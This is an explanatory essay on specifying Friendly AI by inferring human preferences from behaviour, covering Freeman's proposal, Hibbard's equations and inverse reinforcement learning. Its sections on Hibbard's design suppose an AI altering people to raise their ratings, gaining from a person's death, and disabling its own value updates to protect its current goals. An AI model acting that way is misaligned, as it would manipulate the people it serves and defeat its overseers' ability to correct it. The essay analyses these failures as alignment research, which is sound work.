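# Defining Friendly AI by inferring and averaging human preferences

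## The proposal, the objection and the reply

Friendly AI is a term for a very capable artificial intelligence that reliably benefits people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) applied it to any system at least advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The capital F marks a technical sense, in which "Friendliness" is the property that the system's designers have to specify. A Friendly AI need not be warm or good company. Since about 2015 most researchers have used the term "AI alignment" instead, but it is still difficult to say what such a system should aim at.

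One proposal is for the AI to infer what people want from what they do and act on a weighted average of the results, without being given a list of human values. Critics object that what people want depends on the situation and changes over the years, so there is nothing stable to specify. Defenders answer that the procedure can stay the same while its results vary.

### Why not write the values down

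One of Yudkowsky's reasons for not writing values directly into the machine was that an AI acting in the world will meet situations its programmers never considered. The same system might control a city's traffic or, in the more ambitious scenarios proposed in 2001, manage all the matter in a solar system, and a table of instructions would have to cover both. He therefore made it a design requirement that a Friendly AI not need explicit instructions for every possible situation. He thought this was true of intelligence in general, almost by definition.

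A short statement of principle works little better. Yudkowsky's own quick summary of Friendliness included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he meant it for human listeners, who already know roughly what counts as coercion, and a machine starts without that background. His 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives two examples of simple targets going wrong. An AI whose fixed aim is reward from a button, which users press when the AI pleases them, might fill the solar system with ever larger stored totals of reward. An AI that learned to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiling faces. These thought experiments show that a target can match the designer's intention in every case the designer thought of and depart from it badly elsewhere, though they don't show how likely such an outcome is.

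A much longer list might in principle avoid this. Yudkowsky's essay *Fake Utility Functions* points out that a utility function (the formal statement of what an agent aims at) can have any number of terms. But he also held that human values are numerous and have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that even the shortest complete description of them would be long. Nobody has that description, and a programmer who tried to write it would probably include many of his own opinions. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that programmers should not impress their personal values on a Friendly AI. He called setting its values "an extremely meta operation", in which the programmers choose a method for arriving at values rather than the values themselves. His own candidate, coherent extrapolated volition, is based on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer,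 while the simpler proposal is based on what they want as they are.

### Observe, infer, average, act

A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes. Suppose a woman asks her housemate for an apple. She would most like one from the market, would accept one from the corner shop, and would be unhappy with one the housemate stole from a neighbour's tree. That ranking is her preference, though she didn't state it when she asked. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers, such as 10 for the market apple, 6 for the shop apple and 1 for the stolen one.

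When she chooses between certain outcomes, only the order of the numbers matters, but once there is risk, their sizes matter too. An errand with an even chance of the market apple and the stolen apple is worth (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 to her, less than the shop apple, so she would rather send the housemate to the shop. If we double every number and add three, we get 23, 15 and 5. The gamble is then worth 14 and the shop apple 15, so she still chooses the shop. Her choices therefore can't show which set of numbers is right, which becomes a problem when someone wants to add her numbers to another person's.

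Tim Freeman circulated an unusually concrete version of the proposal on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. In 2007 Wei Dai, another member, asked how an AI told "please get an apple for me" would know what the person wanted, including whether to buy or pick the apple and which store to buy it from. Freeman (2007) replied in *UCaRtMaAI paper* that this depends on the simplest explanations of the person's goals, given everything the AI has seen that person and others do. The AI considers many possible explanations of human behaviour, each ascribing beliefs and goals to people, and gives the simpler ones a higher starting probability. It uses these explanations to estimate each person's utility in a given situation as a whole number between fixed limits (0 to 1023 in Freeman's example). The AI's own utility is a weighted average of these estimates.

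Wei Dai thought this was circular. What a person hopes to achieve by speaking depends on what she expects the AI to do, which depends in turn on what the AI believes about her expectations. Freeman replied that each explanation already contains an estimate of what she thinks the AI will do, and the algorithm does not repeat the reasoning beyond that. Any deeper mutual guessing has to be part of the explanation, where the bias towards simplicity keeps it short. The algorithm therefore returns a definite answer, but Freeman could not work out by hand whether it would be the answer she wanted because, as he put it, he lacked the brainpower to run the algorithm.

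Peter (2007), in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, a review on his Bayesian Investor blog, thought that Freeman's design came close to what people would need if they had unlimited computing power. He found no clear explanation of how the AI would infer utilities from behaviour, though he had not read the source code. He also thought that Freeman trusted his own method too little when he worried about whether the AI would pay the grocer for the apple. If property rights are good for people, Peter argued, an AI that infers human utilities and models the effects of property rights should arrive at them unaided. He added that if it arrived at something else, that might be better, provided other checks showed that the AI really was serving human utility. In this pure form of the proposal, programmers write in no values by hand, not even a rule against theft.

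Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, later put a version of the proposal into equations. The general approach continues as value learning, which de Font-Reaulx (2025) describes as primarily inferring human values from behaviour. He adds that people care about much more than they can show through their actions.

### A moving target

The moving-target objection is that people have no stable preferences for this method to infer. One half of the objection concerns context. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, a reader disputed that anyone can define the target independently of future context. A critic who debated Freeman on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this argument took place, suggested why this might be impossible. Wants may arise only in response to a situation. In his example, a woman called Alice does not care about cookies but cares a great deal about getting her way.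 If the AI shows Alice and Bob one cookie and asks how to divide it, Alice decides that it is hers and threatens a tantrum. If the AI instead tells each of them separately that it will bake a cookie just for them, and asks what should go in it, both are pleased, and neither notices that they are getting only half of the dough. How much Alice wants the whole cookie depends on how the AI makes the offer. The critic concluded that a Friendly AI would end up curating people's wants more than satisfying them.

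The other half concerns time. Another forum participant took the target to be a cleaned-up average of human values, and argued from evolution that no such average stays the same. Values, like height or teeth, vary within a population and can change over generations without any individual changing, because the population gains and loses members. On this view, there is no fixed human nature from which to distil essential values, and freezing today's average would be a mistake because most of the people whose values will matter over the next thousand years have not yet been born.

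The comparison with teeth probably understates how fast preferences change, since upbringing and culture can alter what people want within a generation or two. But the argument doesn't depend on the speed. Even if every person kept the same preferences from adolescence to death, the average would change as people with different preferences replaced those who died. An AI that computed the average once and enforced it would hold later people to preferences they had abandoned or never had, a danger known as lock-in.

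### One rule, many outputs

Defenders can accept all of these facts and still deny that they make Friendliness impossible to specify. The definition of "the current price of bread" stays the same when the price changes. Similarly, an AI could have a fixed process for inferring what people want from evidence about them, and run it again whenever the evidence changes. One defender on LessWrong answered the evolutionary argument along these lines, arguing that if enough people agree that values should keep changing, a procedure that consults people will have updating built into it.

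Yudkowsky's paper of 2001 contains an earlier example with the same structure. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, are violently divided over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer traffic accidents, so a perfectly Friendly traffic controller would direct cars to whichever side minimises them. This is a weaker answer to the moving-target objection than it looks, because the two parties already share a value and disagree about a testable fact. The critics had in mind cases where the value itself changes, which counting accidents cannot settle.

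The reply is also ambiguous. It may mean only that the rule is the same everywhere, as an instruction to read the price off the baker's board is the same in Lagos and in Oslo. A procedure like this is context-independent, but that is easy to achieve, because a program can take the context as an input. A rule that the AI should obey whoever spoke to it last is also context-independent, but it would not count as Friendly.

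A more ambitious defender would claim that the output does not depend on accidents of circumstance. On the morning before a storm, the baker's board may show a panic price, and someone who wants to know what bread usually costs would be right to distrust it. Presumably Alice's share of the dough should not depend on how the AI happened to phrase its offer either. But applying the same rule throughout does not ensure this. Someone has to decide which circumstances are accidents and which are good reasons for wanting something different, and that judgement needs a separate argument.

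For a powerful AI, it matters even more whether the output is independent of the AI's own actions. If the man reading the price of bread is also the largest buyer in town, his purchases change the price he reads. An AI that scores outcomes by people's preferences may be in the same position. It could raise the score by giving people what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to provide, following the same fixed rule either way. This kind of independence also needs an argument, and the bread analogy does not provide one.

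Yudkowsky had identified a related problem in 2001. He wrote that a real Friendly AI should be sensitive to its programmers' intentions and should not blindly follow a definition that no longer matches those intentions. A constant rule can still be wrong, and keeping it constant won't reveal the mistake.

### The parts of the rule

Since so much depends on what goes into the rule, it helps to have a notation that keeps the ingredients apart. The following is a convenience for that purpose, and no participant in the debate wrote the proposal in quite this form:

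U(x) = Σ_d w_d · u_d(x; m, c, s)

Here x is an outcome and U(x) is the score that the AI gives it. The sum runs over persons d, u_d is the AI's estimate of the utility of x for person d, and w_d is that person's weight. The estimate depends on three choices that someone has to make and defend: an error model m, an assumption about how people's behaviour departs from their preferences; a context c, in which the AI reads the preferences; and a moment of evaluation s, when it reads them.

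Suppose Ann and Ben share a kitchen, and an AI decides whether the radio plays at breakfast. It estimates Ann's utility at 900 for music and 400 for silence, and Ben's at 200 for music and 800 for silence. With weights of 0.5 each, music scores 550 and silence 600, so the radio stays off. With the same utilities but weights of 0.6 for Ann and 0.4 for Ben, music scores 620 and silence 560, so the radio goes on.

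In *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, Freeman (2007) gave each person two weights rather than a single w_d. A compassion coefficient multiplies any benefit that the AI brings them, and a respect coefficient multiplies any harm. If the two are equal, he expected "Robin Hood" behaviour, in which the AI takes money, or even internal organs, from one person because another needs them slightly more. If respect is far greater than compassion, the AI tends to do nothing, since almost every action harms somebody a little. He guessed at a ratio of about 10. With that ratio, the AI would leave the radio in Ann and Ben's kitchen as it found it, because turning it on would count as 500 − 6,000 and turning it off as 600 − 5,000, both negative. Freeman based the ratio partly on a moral opinion, since he disliked violent crime and wanted respect to be as high as possible while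 still leaving the AI motivated to prevent most of it. Peter complained of something similar when he wrote that Freeman's paper "fiddles with parameters" to obtain results that fit present intuitions.

The other symbols raise problems too. Suppose the AI has watched Ben switch the radio on most mornings. If m assumes that people do what they like best, Ben likes music, and the estimate of 800 for silence is wrong. If m allows for habit, he may hate music and switch the radio on anyway. Freeman relied on simplicity to choose between such explanations, but Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity is not enough. The choice of c matters because Ben may want silence only after a night shift. The range of d leaves open whether the sum includes a child who will be living in that kitchen in ten years.

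The moment s again raises the question of the AI's own influence. Ben may dislike the radio in January but be fond of it by March, after hearing it every day in February. If the AI judges February by his January preferences, it should have left the radio off. If it judges by his March preferences, it was right to play the radio, but playing it is also what produced those preferences.

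## A worked-out design: modelling people and averaging their ratings

Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made a definite choice for each of these ingredients in his equations, but he started from a much simpler idea. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) argued against governing intelligent machines by laws, because laws are ambiguous and he feared "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted simple machines to learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned ability permanently into more intelligent machines, whose reward would rise when people were happy and fall when they were unhappy. He warned against using a single number such as average happiness, since a machine might raise the average by causing the deaths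 of unhappy people.

Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a machine able to do that would recognise human expressions better than people do, so it would not mistake a tiny smiley for a human smile. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that this confuses telling two things apart with putting them in the right class. Any computer can tell two different images apart by comparing their pixels, but whether both count as smiles depends on a concept that the training examples don't fully determine. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. A vast number of these divisions classify every picture the AI has seen the same way but classify molecular smileys differently.

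He illustrated this with a story that he said might not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then sorted another 100 photographs correctly. On the Pentagon's own photographs it did no better than chance. The researchers had taken their tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

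In a June email exchange headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied that people largely agree about what is human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if its reward depended on it. But *Magical Categories* contains another objection that applies even if the AI recognises smiles perfectly. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work, but once it is powerful enough, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles. In 2004 Hibbard had proposed using people's expressions of agreement to correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky thought a powerful AI would respond by mass-producing things that resembled agreement.

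Hibbard changed his position in stages. In the emails he withdrew the permanent, built-in recogniser and said the AI should keep learning to recognise people and their emotions. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admitted a more serious mistake: the AI would do best by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He called the smiley-face argument moot, but the mistake he admitted is very close to Yudkowsky's example of the permanent smiles.

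Hibbard presented a replacement the same year in a conference paper. The paper won a safety prize from the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, according to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's dated list of his writings. Chapter 7 of his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives the fuller version.

### A first agent that only observes

The chapter begins with evidence that people can't write down their own values accurately. In one experiment, men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many of the men happily explained why they had preferred it. Hibbard therefore wanted a machine to learn values statistically, as translation programs had improved by learning from large samples of real language. But learning values accurately requires a powerful AI, which isn't safe until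 it has learned them.

His way out is to use two agents in succession. The first, π_model, only learns a model of the world:

λ(h_m) = argmax_{q ∈ Q} P(h_m | q) · φ(q)

Here h_m is the record of all actions and observations up to moment m, and q is a computer program that might describe the world, taken from a set Q of such programs. P(h_m | q) is the probability of the record if q is correct. φ(q) is the probability of q before any evidence, and it is higher for shorter programs. "Argmax" selects the program with the highest product of these two probabilities, which is called λ(h_m). Suppose each extra bit of length halves φ. A 10-bit program that gives the record a probability of 0.128 scores 0.128/1,024, or 0.000125. That beats a 12-bit program that gives the record a probability of 0.4, since 0.4/4,096 is about 0.000098. If the 12-bit program kept fitting better as the record grew, it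 would soon overtake the 10-bit one.

To learn how people respond to an AI's actions, π_model needs a record that includes those actions, but for safety it must not act itself. Hibbard instead has surrogate agents act, one for each person d on a list D. Each surrogate communicates only with its own person and never with other surrogates, so none can build a model of society that would make it dangerous. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard's 2012 conference paper, describes the surrogates as safe and of human-level ability. The design therefore doesn't entirely avoid the problem it started with, because somebody must first build a safe, human-level AI for each person on the list.

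According to Proposition 7.1, π_model will report its model accurately and will take no unintended instrumental actions, meaning steps that help with almost any goal, such as seizing resources. The proof treats the product P(h_m | q) · φ(q) as the agent's implicit utility function. The record is complete before the agent starts to calculate, so its report cannot change the record or raise the product. The agent also makes no predictions, so it cannot foresee what its report will lead people to do. π_model therefore has no motive to mislead. The proof doesn't show that the model is right about people, which the second agent depends on.

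### Asking modelled people for ratings

The second agent, π_act, acts in the world and chooses what to do by looking at possible futures inside the model. In the simplest version of the design, it asks the modelled version of each person in a future to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. Equation 7.7 gives the estimate:

u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z″ | z′) · w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′)

In this equation, z′ is one detailed course of events inside the model, and h_d(z′) is what person d experiences in it. The left-hand side is the value that d, as she is at the end of z′, gives to that experience. Each z″ continues z′ with the agent asking its question and the modelled d replying within a reasonable time. P(z″ | z′) is the probability of that continuation, w(z″) is the number d gives, and both sums run over all such continuations. Suppose the modelled Ann answers 0.9 with probability 0.6, answers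 0.5 with probability 0.3, and otherwise fails to answer in time. Her rating is (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5)/(0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.77. For young children, the agent asks the modelled parents or guardians instead.

This is how Hibbard answers the part of the moving-target objection about context. Breakfast after a night shift and breakfast on a day off belong to different futures, and the modelled Ben rates each one, so nobody has to say how much he likes silence in general. Alice's two cookie offers also lead to separate futures with separate ratings, so the procedure can stay the same while her wants vary.

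Hibbard notes that people's values vary with whatever has recently primed them, and he expects an average over many people to filter out such inconsistencies. Averaging should filter out random inconsistencies, but the question itself can also prime people. If its wording pushes everyone's answer the same way, the error remains in the average.

The design also accepts the modelled answers as they are, so it depends on the model to reproduce what people would say. Engineers don't need to understand how the model does this, which Hibbard counts as an advantage because nobody knows how to read human motives out of such a program. But the model is built from a record of ordinary life, and a powerful AI could bring about futures unlike anything in that record. The modelled Ann might not react to those futures as Ann would. This is the same problem as the molecular smileys, except that the model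 has to predict a reply instead of recognising a smile.

Equation 7.8 averages the ratings:

u(h′, z′) = Σ_{d ∈ D} u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) / |D|

The new symbols are h′, the agent's own actions and observations in that future, and |D|, the number of people on the list. Each person's weight w_d in U(x) is therefore 1/|D|. The agent then averages over the courses of events that fit h′, weighted by probability, and adds up the scores of successive moments, discounting later ones slightly. Hibbard acknowledges that calculating this exactly would take more resources than the universe contains. A real system would have to approximate it, for instance by sampling possible courses of events.

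### Letting people as they are now judge the future

Equation 7.8 has the same flaw Hibbard found in his own 2001 proposal. The people who give the ratings live in the future the AI creates, so the AI can raise the ratings by altering the people. Suppose an AI could either repair a village's bus service or change the villagers so that they enjoy waiting at bus stops. If villagers with a good bus service would rate their lives at 0.8 and the altered villagers would rate theirs at 0.95, the AI would alter the villagers.

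Hibbard fixes this by having people as they are now rate the future. He replaces u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) with u_d(z_m)(h_d(z′)), where z_m is a course of events that ends at the present moment m. Today's villagers would rate both futures, perhaps giving the buses 0.8 and the alteration 0.1, so the AI would repair the buses. Changing people no longer helps the AI, because their later ratings don't enter the calculation.

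Present people haven't lived through the future they are judging, so the agent has to show it to them. It connects two copies of the model, one set in the present and one in the future. The modelled Ann of today explores the sights and sounds of a short interval at the end of z′ and then gives her number. Equation 7.9 is the same weighted average as before, with a general starting point z_x in place of z′:

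u_d(z_x)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z″ | z_x) · w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z_x)

Here z_x is a course of events up to the moment of rating, and each z″ now continues z_x with Ann's visit to the future and her answer. The agent can't know the exact state of the world at that moment, so equation 7.10 averages over every z_x that fits the record h_x up to that time, weighting each by its probability. Equation 7.11 averages over the people on the list, and 7.12 over the courses of events that fit the future h′. The resulting utility function, u(h_m, h_x, h′), has three arguments. The record h_m supplies the model, h_x fixes the moment at which people give their ratings, and h′ is the future they rate. Equation 7.13 sets h_x equal to h_m, so the raters are the people of the present. In the notation of U(x), this sets the moment of evaluation s to now.

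How well this protects people depends on whether they can spot an unwelcome change in what the agent shows them. In the 2012 paper Hibbard conceded that a modelled person visualises the future rather than experiencing it, and that human values don't meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function. He had no proof that π_act would avoid all unintended behaviour, but he argued that it would not cause human extinction, because every sane person would give that outcome nearly the lowest rating. This is reasonable if the agent correctly predicts extinction and correctly models people's reactions to it, but he assumed both.

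### Adding the ratings and helping the worst off

Hibbard also concedes that there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's utility numbers. He adds them anyway because he thinks the alternative is an AI that serves one person, who would become a dictator. The limits of 0 and 1 roughly normalise the ratings, which he compares to "one person, one vote". They cap each person's influence but don't make it equal. Someone whose ratings run from 0.5 to 0.6 has a tenth of the influence of someone who uses the whole scale, and someone who gives every future the same rating has none.

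A plain average can also favour a future in which most people do well and a few do very badly. Hibbard considers an alternative that he draws from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities should most benefit the least well-off. Equation 7.14 scores each future by the lowest rating that anyone gives it:

u(h′, z′, h_x) = min_{d ∈ D} u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′))

Here u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′)) is the rating that person d gives at the end of h_x, and "min" takes the smallest of these ratings. Hibbard rejects this rule partly because he thinks it is politically unrealistic, since even the most progressive societies help people other than the least contented. The rule also fails if one person is inconsolable and rates every future 0, because the minimum is then always 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one future over another.

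His compromise, equation 7.15, passes each rating through a function f before averaging:

u(h′, z′, h_x) = Σ_{d ∈ D} f(u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′))) / |D|

The function f turns a number between 0 and 1 into another number between 0 and 1. It always rises, but less and less steeply, which makes it concave, so improving a low rating adds more than improving a high one by the same amount. Hibbard compares it to progressive taxation. He doesn't choose a particular f, but f(r) = r(3 − r)/2, where r is the rating, meets his conditions. With this f, raising someone from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 0.26, while raising someone from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.14. The three rules can each choose a different future for the same three people:

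| Future | Ratings | Plain average | Lowest rating | Average after applying f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.90, 0.90 | **0.633** | 0.10 | 0.678 |
| B | 0.30, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.600 | 0.30 | **0.697** |
| C | 0.31, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.310 | **0.31** | 0.417 |

The lowest-rating rule selects C, where two people lose most of what they have so that the worst off gains 0.01. The compromise avoids that, but how much it protects a badly-off minority depends on the f the designers choose.

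### Who is on the list

When the designers create π_act, they compile a list D of the people alive at that moment. If the agent could count anyone who existed in the future, it could raise the average by creating people who were easy to please.

Hibbard assigns a rating of 0 to anyone on the list who has died by the moment of rating. Suppose three people would rate a plan at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, an average of 0.6. If the first person dies and the agent drops her from the calculation, the average rises to 0.8, so the agent gains from her death. Hibbard had warned of this danger in 2001. If she counts as 0, the average falls to about 0.53. Neither approach works well under the lowest-rating rule. Counting one dead person as 0 would hold the score at 0 whatever the agent did, and leaving her out could again reward the agent for her death.

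### Learning the ratings again

On its own, the rule that present people judge the future would lock in their current values. Hibbard asks whether people today would want their world "run according to human prejudices of past centuries". He expects people to keep changing as they become richer, more intelligent and better educated, and he thinks an AI serving their old values would be a catastrophe. In Section 7.6 of the book, π_act therefore periodically updates its record, learns a new model and collects the ratings again. Hibbard also suggests that the existing members of D could decide by consensus who counts as human, so that D could include new kinds of beings.

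This is Hibbard's answer to the part of the objection about time. The ratings change while the procedure for obtaining them stays the same. But he concedes that the agent would not choose to re-learn the ratings. An agent that maximises a utility function will normally avoid replacing it, because the new one would lead it to pursue something else. Hibbard makes re-learning part of the agent's definition, whether or not it scores well by the current ratings.

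The agent then has a reason to resist its own design. Suppose a town's residents now rate a car park at 0.8 and a public garden at 0.4, and the agent predicts that in ten years they will reverse those ratings. It can also predict that after the next update it will dig up the car park. That is a loss by the present ratings, and the agent could prevent it by disabling the update or try to stop the residents from changing their minds. Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition.

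Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, proposed a way round it, which is also in chapter 8 of the book. The agent keeps a record of how its past actions scored, with each action rated by people as they were just before it. From this record it learns to predict the scores of new actions. Since the record already includes the changes in people's ratings, the agent learns the updating along with everything else and has no fixed set of ratings to defend. But it could now gain by altering people, because their later ratings count again. To prevent this, Hibbard compares two ratings of the same events. In simplified notation:

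δ(n) = V(n) − V(before)

V(n) is the combined score of all events from the agent's action up to the present, as rated by people as they were at a later step n. V(before) is the score of the same events as rated by people as they were just before the action. Both scores use the model the agent had just before the action. If the difference δ is positive, people rated those events more highly after the action than they would have before it. In the strictest version, an action scores 0 if δ is positive at any later step. Two looser versions use only the average of δ or its trend. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that this would prevent the agent from altering people in future, and hoped at best to estimate the probability of failure.

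The test also penalises changes that people might welcome. Suppose an AI teaches a woman to read. Beforehand she would have rated the years that followed at 0.5, because she saw little value in books, and afterwards she rates them at 0.8. The difference is positive, so if others respond as she does, the strictest version gives the teaching a score of 0. It would give the same score if the AI had tampered with her brain to make her easier to please. Hibbard wanted the AI to keep up with people as they became better educated, but this rule would give it a reason not to educate them.

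## Inferring what people want from what they do

Hibbard's agent gets its utility values by asking modelled people, and it accepts their answers as given. Most work on value learning instead infers what people want from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the machine looks for behaviour that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function that would produce it. A reward function is a utility function broken down into steps, so the difference matters little for this problem.

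Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about a dispute over this method, describes a successful use. Researchers built a model of helicopter flight with a few unknown values and had a skilled pilot fly. An AI worked out the values from her flying and then flew the helicopter. The machine does not have to adopt the goals it infers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot watching someone in the morning should learn that she wants coffee, but should not want coffee itself. Its aim is to serve her reward function, whatever that turns out to be.

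A skilled pilot's preferences are easier to infer from her actions because her flying is close to the best way of getting what she wants. People make more mistakes when they are half asleep, for example, and the method has to make some allowance for this.

### Choices with noise in them

The usual allowance is to treat mistakes as random noise:

P(x) ∝ exp(β · u(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that the person chooses option x, u(x) is its utility to her, and β measures how consistently she chooses what she prefers. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. If β is 0, she picks at random, and as β grows, she picks the best option more reliably.

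Suppose a woman chooses A over B 73% of the time. The model implies that the odds of her choosing A are exp(β · (u(A) − u(B))). The odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, so β · (u(A) − u(B)) is about ln 2.7, or 1. We can infer only this product from her choices. A might be worth 1 more to her than B, with β equal to 1, or 10 more, with β equal to 0.1. A strong preference with a lot of noise therefore produces the same choices as a weak preference with little noise. More observations would make the 73% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't separate β from the difference in utility.

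As with the numbers for the apples, this matters only once the AI adds her utilities to other people's. Suppose Ann chooses music on 73% of mornings and Ben chooses silence on 73%. If the AI assumes the same β for both, their preferences cancel out. But if Ben is barely awake and his β is a tenth of Ann's, silence is worth ten times as much to him as music is to her, and the AI should leave the radio off.

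A more serious weakness is that many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose a man presses the snooze button on nine mornings out of ten and regrets it every time. The odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so the model implies that he prefers ten more minutes in bed to arriving on time by 2.2/β. A longer record of the same behavior would only strengthen that inference. Mindermann and Armstrong cite earlier experiments in which repeated mistakes led to similar errors under the noisy-choice model.

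The designers also have to choose β. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested different values in a simulation where a robot learned a simulated person's preferences from their route across a grid. With β near 0, the robot treated the route as random and learned nothing. With β very high, it assumed the route was perfect and couldn't distinguish between the many preferences that share the same perfect route. It did best with a value in between. This result helps with tuning a robot, but it doesn't show how consistent any real person is.

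### Three explanations of one morning

Since people make systematic mistakes, an AI might try to learn the mistakes and the preferences together. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that behaviour alone can't separate them. In their notation, π is a person's policy, or what she would do in every possible situation. R is her reward function, and p is her "planner", which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all her rationality, biases and bad habits. A pair (p, R) explains her behaviour if p(R) = π. The planner corresponds to the error model m in U(x).

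Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Every reward function then fits the behaviour. Ben's habit of switching on the radio illustrates the three most important of the resulting explanations.

| Explanation | What Ben wants | How he chooses | What an AI serving him would do |
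|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Music | Takes the action with the highest reward | Play music |
| Anti-rational | Silence | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Keep the radio off |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a routine that ignores reward | Anything at all |

The rational explanation assigns a reward of 1 to whatever Ben would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational one reverses the sign of the rewards and has him seek the lowest. The indifferent one sets every reward to 0 and writes his behaviour into the planner. All three predict the same behaviour in every situation. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the AI already knows Ben's whole policy, including what he would do in situations that never arise, so further observation cannot help it choose between them.

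Drawing on an earlier result about corrupted rewards, they show that whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. For example, if the AI can only play music or keep quiet, and the evidence doesn't show which Ben wants, its safest option is to toss a coin, which on average is half as bad as choosing wrong.

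### Why simplicity doesn't choose between them

Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that preferring simple explanations, as Freeman did, doesn't exclude explanations that seem absurd, such as that Ben spends his life carefully defeating his own wishes.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so the simplest explanation is the one with the shortest program. If an explanation (p, R) fits Ben, running p on R generates his behaviour, π. A program for the explanation therefore needs only a short addition to become a program for π, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But the three explanations in the table are scarcely longer than that, because each consists of Ben's behaviour and a short instruction such as "do this whatever the reward". If the shortest program for his behaviour were a million bits long and the instruction took another hundred,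 the indifferent explanation would take 1,000,100 bits. A true account of his wishes and weaknesses could be only trivially shorter.

A true account of Ben's behaviour is probably much longer, because it must specify how far his choices depart from his interests in each situation. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this takes a great deal of information beyond the behaviour itself. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of their choices would need the right size of effect for each good. There is also no settled human standard for interpreting behaviour that could be copied. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Participants in another study disagreed about which choices between gambles were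 rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

This last step is a conjecture, as they acknowledge. They couldn't prove it without a formal definition of a reasonable explanation, and anyone who had one would have nearly solved the problem already. But another part of the result does not depend on the conjecture. We can reverse the sign of every reward in the true explanation and have the planner reverse the signs back before it uses them. The behaviour is the same, and the new explanation is only a few instructions longer. So even if the true explanation of Ben's behaviour were the simplest, one that gave him exactly the opposite preferences would be nearly as simple.

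"Nearly" leaves some room for doubt. With a prior like Hibbard's, an explanation ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less likely, so a short instruction could matter. But an instruction to choose the lowest number is about as short as one to choose the highest, so program length gives no reason to think that high numbers mark what Ben wants. The lengths also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation of Ben is the single symbol 0, but she would have to know the explanation first. The theorem therefore assumes a "reasonable" language, a term with no agreed definition. Simplicity still fails to single out the true explanation when a program's running time counts as well as its length, according to a proof that Mindermann and Armstrong sketch in an appendix.

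Their result doesn't affect Hibbard's π_model, because that agent uses simplicity only to predict what people will do, and all three explanations of Ben predict equally well. Freeman hoped simplicity would also show what people want, and the result rules that out. Preferences may still be knowable, since people judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and the practical question is how an AI could get them.

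### Writing the mistakes into the model

The most direct reply is to build the known human biases into the planner. If an AI models people as perfect decision-makers and looks for the simplest utility function that fits, the result will include their confirmation bias, hindsight bias and limited intelligence as though people valued these things. The LessWrong post *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* therefore proposes adding every bias that psychologists have found to the model and then inferring the utility function again. Anything psychologists have missed will still end up among the inferred values, perhaps permanently.

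To find the missing biases, the author suggests paying a representative sample of people to perform tasks with simple goals while the AI records everything they do. Since the goal is known, any departure from the best way of reaching it would count as a mistake. This avoids Mindermann and Armstrong's result, but only because the experimenter supplies the goal. Someone paid to sort beads quickly may also want to look careful or chat with the person at the next table, and the AI would record the resulting delays as errors. The AI would also have to assume that people make the same mistakes when sorting beads as they do in decisions about marriage or careers.

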